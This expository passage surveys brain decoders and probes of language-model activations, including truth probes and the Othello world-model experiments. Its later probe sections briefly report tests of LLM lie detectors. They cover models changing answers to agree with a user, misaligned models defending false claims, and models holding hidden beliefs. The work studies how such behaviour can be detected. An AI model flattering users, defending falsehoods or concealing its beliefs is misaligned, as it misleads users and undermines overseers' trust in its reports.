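Language decoders mostly don't rely on people's reports, even though people can tell researchers far more than monkeys can. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI scans into running text. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work. The labels used to train the decoder were the words of the stories, so nobody had to describe their thoughts.

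The decoder works by guessing and checking. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-1, to turn the words of the stories into lists of numbers, then fitted a linear model that predicts a person's brain responses from those numbers. For a new scan, a language model generates several possible continuations of the text. The linear model predicts the brain activity each would produce, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predictions best match the scan. It then repeats the process for the next few words.

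When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It did much better than chance on new stories and could tell which of five short stories a participant was imagining telling. When participants watched silent films, it roughly described the events. But it got most words wrong. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found a word-overlap score of about 0.23 to 0.25 for one participant's test story, so roughly a quarter of the decoded words matched.

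A decoder can produce fluent output while getting little information from the brain. Suvakovic and colleagues built a decoder around a newer language model, Llama 3.2, and tested whether it could pick the next word of a story from 100 candidates. It was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. When they replaced all the brain data with zeros, it was still right about 43 per cent of the time, because the language model had been predicting the next word from the words before it. Any decoder that contains a language model needs this control to show how much of its accuracy comes from the brain data.

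**Training time and transfer between people.** The 2023 decoder worked only for the person whose data it was trained on. To get around this, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on two people's brain activity during 10 hours of stories, then learned how to convert a third person's activity into the activity the other two would have shown. When they used 70 minutes of stories to learn the conversion, the transferred decoder scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance on a measure of similarity in meaning. It scored 8.3 when they used 70 minutes of silent films, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on 10 hours of the third person's own data. Luck can't explain scores this high, but the decoded text may still have been inaccurate.

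Because the films were silent, the researchers could learn to decode language from the third person's brain without that person hearing any words. Someone who can't follow speech could therefore take part, and someone who agreed only to watch films might not expect the recordings to be used to decode language.

Combining data from several people doesn't always improve decoding. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that decoders were still improving after 13.5 hours of training data per person, but that adding other people's data made them no more accurate. Adding that data may not have helped because the study had few participants and a lot of data from each. It also found that current decoders capture syntax better than meaning, which is some evidence against the view that they read thoughts.

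A much larger study had more success. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, analysed scans of 227 people who had heard or read stories in Chinese, English or French. Their decoder outperformed the 2023 method on every dataset and measure. When they trained it on people hearing one language and tested it on people hearing another, its output scored higher than text generated without brain data in all six language pairings. The decoder still used a separate conversion step for each person's scans before passing them to the part shared by everyone.

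Guo and colleagues explain this transfer by comparing distances between brain responses. Two events in a story that produced very different patterns in Chinese listeners also tended to produce very different patterns in French listeners, even though the patterns themselves differed from person to person. Some theories of content rely on this kind of structural correspondence, and it means that what researchers learn from volunteers who talk can help them decode the brain activity of someone who has said nothing. But the decoder finds meanings by matching brain activity to numbers from BLOOM, a language model trained on human writing in 46 languages, so those numbers already reflect how people use words.

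*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) reports that, by a participant's second visit, researchers could recover pictures the participant had seen about 10 seconds earlier. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues used electrical and magnetic recordings from 723 people to identify single words, including some that were not in the training data. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that a system from Meta reconstructs typed sentences from magnetic scans with 29 per cent of characters wrong on average. The volunteers typed sentences they had memorised, so the researchers knew the correct character for every keystroke.

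When judging a decoder, it is important to check whether the test sentences were new, or only the recordings or the people. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that a decoder may recover a familiar sentence from a new recording but do badly on text that was not in its training data. A test on new people can still reuse sentences from training, so the decoder may only be recognising those sentences, like an observer who has memorised some of Dennett's light-bulb patterns but can't read new ones.

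Participants in the 2023 study could stop the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing by naming and imagining animals or by silently telling themselves a different story. They did this by thinking about something else, so the result doesn't show that people can hide a thought while having it. They also knew when the scanner was running. Tang and Huth's later method still needs the person to cooperate while the researchers collect the alignment data. But as *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) notes, a method that needs less data from a person also reduces what that person must agree to.

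**Imagined pictures and inner speech.** Researchers can compare a decoder's output with a photograph someone is looking at, but they have no such record of a picture someone imagines. The documentation for *AVID* (2026), a set of scans of people picturing what they hear, acknowledges that it has no unique correct image for what a participant imagined. The researchers also selected volunteers who said that their imagery was vivid, so they relied on testimony before scanning began. *Seeing Without Seeing* warns that a decoder might even produce an image that the person would sincerely deny having imagined. The decoder could be mistaken, or it could have detected activity that never reached the person's awareness, and there is currently no good way to tell which.

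Inner speech has the same problem. In *MindAlign*, Liu and Kobayashi (2026) had people silently compose descriptions of pictures and decoded the descriptions better than random baselines. The picture limits what a person is likely to be saying to themselves, whereas an unprompted train of thought has no such limit. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) therefore proposes training a decoder mostly on recordings of people reading or listening, with comprehension questions to check their attention, and using a much smaller set of inner-speech recordings at the end.

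### Patients who cannot move

Some people with severe brain injuries show no sign of understanding speech. Doctors have traditionally judged these patients' awareness by how they move, but a patient may be aware and unable to move on request. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a case that gave strong evidence of this possibility. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her apartment. Each request produced activity in the brain areas that healthy volunteers used for the same task.

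In the largest recent study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues tested 353 adults at six centres using fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) had brain activity showing that they followed commands. Just over half of the 60 already showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but the rest had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

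The test misses many people. Of the 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, only 43, or 38 per cent, passed it. Even among healthy volunteers, tested in small groups at each centre, the figure ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, so a patient who fails may still be aware. The results also varied widely between centres, from 2 to 45 per cent, and fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate, or that the two methods may measure different things. Such poor agreement makes it risky to rely on a single positive result for one patient.

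It is unclear whether scanning a patient who has been asked to imagine playing tennis counts as inspecting her brain or as hearing from her by another route. Her response is more like squeezing a doctor's hand than like testimony in the strict sense, because she isn't saying anything about her own states. The scan shows that she understood the request and acted on it, which is a lot to learn, but the researchers chose the content and only had to detect whether she complied. If she had thought about her sister instead, the test would have come back negative.

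The same activity can become testimony once researchers give it a meaning. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues asked one patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and moving around a familiar place for "no", and he correctly answered five of six questions about his family. Nobody could have found those meanings by studying his brain, because he and the researchers had only just agreed on them. Descartes allowed gestures to count as speech, and he could have counted this too. Doctors who asked such a patient whether he was in pain would have to trust his answer about as much as they would a spoken one.

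Some evidence doesn't depend on the patient's cooperation. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from those whose brains respond to speech without any evidence of conscious processing. For the second group, doctors can tell that speech has reached the brain, but not whether the patient has understood it.

### Information for the experimenter and for the brain

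Researchers often treat being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein call this inference the decoder's dictum, and they think it is false. Decoding shows that the information is available to an experimenter with a computer and a set of labels, which the brain doesn't have.

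Many neuroscientists try to answer this objection by using only linear decoders, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. A neuron could plausibly do something similar with its inputs, so the brain could probably read whatever a linear decoder can, but that doesn't show that it does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A linear decoder might easily extract the texture of the walls from the rat's brain activity, even though that information doesn't affect where the rat goes.

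Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend linking decoding to behaviour. A decoder that sorts brain patterns into "animal" and "not an animal" draws a boundary between the two groups. If people take longer to categorise objects whose patterns lie close to the boundary, the brain may be using a similar distinction. Such a link is better evidence than decoding alone, although something else could make an object both slow to categorise and hard to decode.

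The objection has little force against the studies of area MT, because stimulating the area changed the monkeys' choices. It is much stronger against the language decoders. The decoder in the 2023 study could recover most of the same word sequences from one region as from the whole brain, and it did about as well with another region. This doesn't show which region the person relies on to understand the story. Guo and colleagues measured how much each part of the cortex contributed to decoding by removing its data and seeing how much worse the decoder got. This shows where the decoder gets its information, but the brain may get it from somewhere else. AI researchers face the same objection when they train probes on a network's activations.

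### Has anyone observed a neural representation?

Thomson and Piccinini think that neuroscientists have repeatedly answered the objection. They argue that theorists first proposed representations to explain behaviour, but neuroscientists now observe and manipulate them in the laboratory, as they do neurons. They set three criteria for a sensory representation. The signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond systematically to similar states of the world, and the system must use the signals to guide its behaviour. Signals in MT meet all three. Cells there respond to motion, the motion each responds to most strongly varies in an orderly way across the area, and interfering with the cells changes the monkey's behaviour.

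They also define content. By their definition, a sensory state represents that something is so if the system has the function of producing that state to carry that information and guide behaviour accordingly. This is a version of the theories about biological function that led to conflicting conclusions about the frog. Experimenters can observe the cells, the dots and the choices, but they also need to accept the definition to conclude that they have observed a representation.

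Thomson and Piccinini say that neuroscientists already agree that such signals are representations. Favela and Machery's survey makes this doubtful, because the neuroscientists who took it were on average undecided about whether activity in the face area represented faces. Thomson and Piccinini don't claim to explain how someone can think of one thing in two different ways, so the experiments on MT don't answer Searle's question about water and H2O.

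In *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2023), Marco Facchin denies the central claim, but he is asking about structural representations, a more demanding kind that works like a map. He adopts four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. The relations among the map's parts must mirror those among the things they represent. This similarity must guide what the system does, and be able to do so when the thing represented is absent. The system must also be able to detect the map's errors. For the first condition, Facchin requires each part of the map to stand for exactly one thing, and one relation on the map to stand for one relation in the world throughout. A map that put Paris and Rome on the same dot would fail, and so would one that showed some distances by spacing and others by colour.

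He considers single neurons, the brain's maps and the more abstract spaces that researchers use to describe the activity of many neurons at once, and concludes that none of them qualifies. The primary visual cortex shows how hard the test is to pass. Neighbouring points in the visual field mostly have neighbouring places on the cortex, but the centre of the field takes up far more cortex than the edges, so two shapes that are very close together in view can be quite far apart on the cortex. Anyone who reads distance on the cortex as distance in the world will therefore get it wrong, but would do much better by reading only which points are neighbours. It isn't clear why the brain couldn't do that too.

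The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Facchin could accept that MT carries information about motion and that the monkey uses it, and still deny that MT resembles motion the way a map resembles a country. That denial is a problem for philosophers who think structural resemblance explains how content can have effects in the brain. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what the monkey's cells respond to and whether the monkey uses them.

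Facchin also remarks that looking at neurons can reveal at most the vehicle, because a representation is a relation between the vehicle and something else. The experiments on MT support this, since the researchers could identify the cells' preferred directions because they controlled the dots. If they had recorded the same cells without knowing what was on the screen, they would have seen some columns fire more than others, but they could not have told from the recording that the difference had to do with motion.

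## Evidence from correlation: probes trained on a network's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, or of the world, from a neural network's activations, roughly as a linear decoder does from brain activity.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They fed 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. At each layer they recorded the activation for the final full stop, since by then the model can have combined information from the whole sentence.

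Each statement supplies an activation h and a label y, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and usually a constant b. It computes:

p(y = 1) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements and kept 478 for testing. They left out b because they had already subtracted the average activation. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies, so researchers often say they have found a "truth direction".

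Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. On the statements about cities, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

A probe's high accuracy is evidence only that the activations carry information about the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats this as one of three conditions for representing the property, along with use of the information and the possibility of error. The accuracy may also come largely from computation done by the probe itself, or from another property that correlates with the labels.

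### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a flexible enough probe, trained on enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. They developed a way to measure this problem, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun", based on the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

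For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "porch" tag 3. ELMo was not trained on these tags, so a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was marginally more accurate on the real tags, but it learned the random ones almost as well. Cutting its extra layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and barely affected its accuracy on the real ones.

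Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent a property best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

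Low selectivity leaves unclear whether the probe relied on the relevant structure, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so it doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. The control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags with a method that had seemed unusually selective in the paper's other tests. Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, but a trained language model may contribute to that success by making words easy to tell apart.

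Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they were detecting something besides position.

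Other controls test whether a probe's success depends on what the network learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers and trained four kinds of truth probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.58, so their original success depended on what the model had learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, recommend checking whether an equally simple probe works on the raw input. Counts of how often words appear together already contain a rough map of the world, so a probe that finds geography in a network trained on such counts may reveal nothing about what the network learned.

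### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can train a probe on statements that are easy to label as true or false, such as statements about where Paris is. They would also like to know what a model represents as true on questions that nobody can answer, or when its output may not match what it has learned. The probe could help in these cases only if it detects something more general than a pattern in the easy statements.

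Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes of a kind that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced. They trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30b, using labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. One probe classified scientific facts with 82.6 per cent accuracy, although its training had included no statements from that set. On negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent, which is below chance. Another probe, trained with the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies added, was only 52.6 per cent accurate on the negated facts.

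The probes had apparently found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. A probe that detected whether the main words belong together would behave like this, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". A control task with random labels would not expose the mistake, because the probe does detect something in the model's activations, even though it isn't truth.

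**Contrast-consistent search.** Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with a rule of logic. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong, so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to 1. They expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by writing each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, and the researchers record an activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise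 the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. By itself, it would allow a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

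Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The activations still contained the right answers when the output had become less reliable.

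CCS didn't completely remove the need for labels. Its loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so somebody has to decide which is which. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the answers. They also suggested a way to decide in principle using conjunctions, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has a z, and does the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are exactly zero. The probe therefore scores as well as a perfect detector of truth.

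The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could be one of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

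Nobody would expect to find these words in real data, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then detected whether Alice thought the review was positive, and their outputs depended little on the review itself. The prompt also said that everyone always copies Alice's answers, so making her opinion prominent would help a model predict the text. That makes the result less damaging, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model itself holds true. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where it mattered.

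The logical rule also added little, since a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most made similar predictions without it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS, too, failed to generalise in basic ways on LLaMA 30b. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

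### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

After these failures, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence (such as between a statement and its negation), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Recent probes do much better on coherence and uniformity than those of 2023, but they still fail in ways that are hard to predict.

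**Negation.** Bao and colleagues suspected that the earlier failures were due to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the corresponding negated statements. The probes transferred for none of the subjects in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success is lenient, but the more capable models clearly did better.

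Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, though the same kind of probe handled them well in the middle layers. The early probes mostly picked up a direction that separates true from false affirmative statements and reverses when the statement contains "not". A second direction, which tracks truth regardless of negation, was about as strong by layer 12 and dominated in later layers.

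Bao and colleagues had probed this model at layer 12, so some of the failures they attributed to smaller models may have come from probing too early a layer. That can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed LLaMA 30b at or near its last layer. Testing only one layer of one model could easily have led an observer to the wrong conclusion about language models in general.

A probe can transfer well to a new subject but poorly to harder questions on the subject it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and at layer 25 it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. But the same probe did much worse on sums with two or three operations.

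A probe for counting also generalized poorly to longer lists. Trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, it scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A new probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction, even though the probe read the activation before the model answered. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more consistently.

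In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of example may pick up a mixture. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

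Probes that judge a model's own answers transfer less well. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop probes from relying on clues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with the correct and the incorrect word, so neither the answer nor the word could predict the label alone. They trained the probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on one test set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other. The new labels beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, but the lowest score is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

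Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks usually beat linear probes, and concluded that a single direction misses part of what the model represents about correctness. Their task may exaggerate the difference. The probe has to compare the added word with the correctness of the answer, and a linear probe can't do that unless the model has already made the comparison. A neural network probe can, so part of its advantage may come from making the comparison itself, the kind of problem Hewitt and Liang warned about.

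A good truth probe's reading should not change when a model only pretends to believe something. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B models to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They then probed the models on claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". The models took on their characters almost perfectly, but the scores for these claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

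The change was larger in models that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad behaviour, where probe scores for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28. When challenged, these models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the role-playing models. This agreement between the probe and the behaviour makes it more plausible that the probe measures something like belief. Models given a deeper form of character training fit this pattern less well, since they defended their false claims 62 per cent of the time although their scores had risen by only 0.12.

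Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. One of their results suggests this. After role-play training, the outdated claims scored 0.43 on average, so they must have started at nearly 0.4, well above ordinary falsehoods. People wrote about the aether for centuries as if it were real, so a probe that partly measured a claim's familiarity would give claims about it a middling score. The model might also be unsure about some of the outdated claims, and the probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

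Average scores can also hide many individual mistakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who deny well-established facts. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, especially when both came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on models with known hidden beliefs and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

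### What the inspector has to supply

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. A researcher who trains one to detect true statements about cities has already decided that truth and cities matter, and the probe will not show whether the model was representing something else. Chalmers notes that standard methods need a separate probe for every proposition, which makes them unsuitable for keeping a running record of whatever a system is thinking.

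The truth probes above are also little help with "The dog is asleep on the porch", because nobody can look up which dog is meant in a reference book. Chalmers describes a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues that comes closer to handling such sentences. They trained a network on descriptions of a small imaginary world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest", and used probes to read off which objects were where. Researchers did something similar with the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. In both cases, the researchers could provide the labels because they knew the state of the world. A researcher could probe Olmo for dogs and porches in the same way by writing thousands of short stories about them.

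In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the work of probing by reading propositions in parts. One probe identifies names, such as Greg, another identifies countries, such as Italy, and a third matches names to countries. Together, their outputs form a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The method can read combinations that nobody has listed, but only from types of name and relation that the researchers chose beforehand.

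Researchers usually label a probe's training data using facts about the world rather than the model's answers, so probes rarely need testimony. But these labels record what is true, and the researcher wants to know what the model represents as true. If a model has absorbed a popular mistake, a probe that matched the truth perfectly would misreport what the model represents. Researchers try to avoid this by training probes on simple facts that the model almost certainly represents correctly, then assuming that the same direction still shows the model's view when it is wrong. They can't easily check that assumption. In their test of answers given to please a user, Ying and colleagues treated the model's answer to the plain question as its real belief. That answer isn't testimony in the strict sense, but using it means relying on the model's words.

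The choice of labels can also introduce errors. Bhandari and colleagues labelled answers with a program that compared each one with a reference answer and counted requests for clarification as wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise several assumptions behind truth probes and use more than two categories. A probe limited to "true" and "false" cannot indicate that a model has no view. Goals are even harder to label. Chalmers points out that a researcher would need independent information about what the system wants. CCS used a rule of logic instead of labels, but people still had to choose the questions, write both answers and decide which side meant "true".

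Even a probe with the right concept and good labels may detect something the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse.

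## Evidence from intervention: changing a state to see what it does

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers change an activation partway through a computation and see what happens to the output.

Imagine a tiny network that decides whether a picture contains a dog. Between input and output it computes only two numbers. The first, h₁, is 2 if there is a dog and 0 if there isn't. The second, h₂, is 4 if there is a dog and 0 if there isn't. The output is 5 × h₁ + 0 × h₂, and anything above 5 counts as "dog". A probe trained on either number would be right every time, so probing can't tell them apart. Changing them can:

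| Picture | Change | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | none | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Dog | set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog | set h₂ to 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| No dog | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog | set h₁ to 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| No dog | set h₂ to 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Only h₁ affects the answer. The 0 in the formula makes this clear in such a small network, but a real network has billions of weights, too many to check by reading them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that one part of a real activation could contain an accurate model of the world while later layers read only another part. The experiment doesn't show whether h₁ means "dog" or "fluffy animal", since the table would be the same either way.

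### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, with 8 layers and 512 numbers in each activation, to predict the next move using only lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4, and no rule that discs change colour.

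One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a copy without any games that opened at C5, which left out a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

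They then trained probes to read from an activation whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained model, so the probe's success depended on what the model had learned.

To edit the board, Li and colleagues kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation until the probe's output showed a different board, for example one with a black disc at E6 instead of a white one. The next layer could partly restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit over several layers.

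Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had nine legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves among them, plus any legal moves that were missing. Across 1,000 edits, the model averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when they scored its original predictions against the edited boards. On another 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These impossible boards are especially good evidence because the model can't have memorised what comes next.

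The experiment didn't use testimony. The model can only output the names of squares, so it couldn't have described its own states. Its moves are ordinary output, like the trained monkey's eye movements. But the researchers knew the rules of Othello and used them to work out where the discs were after each move. Someone with the same lists of moves who had never heard of the game wouldn't have known what to probe for.

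### Black and white, or mine and yours

Even people who knew Othello chose labels that didn't suit the model. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was right about 75 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, and a linear probe then reached 99.6 per cent.

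The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activation at each layer towards "mine" or "yours" by adding a list of numbers to it. This gave an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by pushing towards "empty", with an average of 0.02 mistakes.

On any one turn, "the black disc at E6" and "my disc at E6" can pick out the same disc, much as "water" and "H2O" pick out the same liquid. The original edits worked even though Li and colleagues had described discs by colour, so a successful edit doesn't settle how the model represents the disc. The linear probe is some evidence for "mine". So are the attention heads (parts of a layer that use information from earlier tokens) that attend only to one player's moves. The difference between the two descriptions may lie in the format of the vehicle and not in the content,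 and Searle wouldn't accept either result as evidence of aspectual shape. Still, an inspector can look inside a system for evidence about which description fits better.

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. Suppose a network that calculates gravity contains a unit whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

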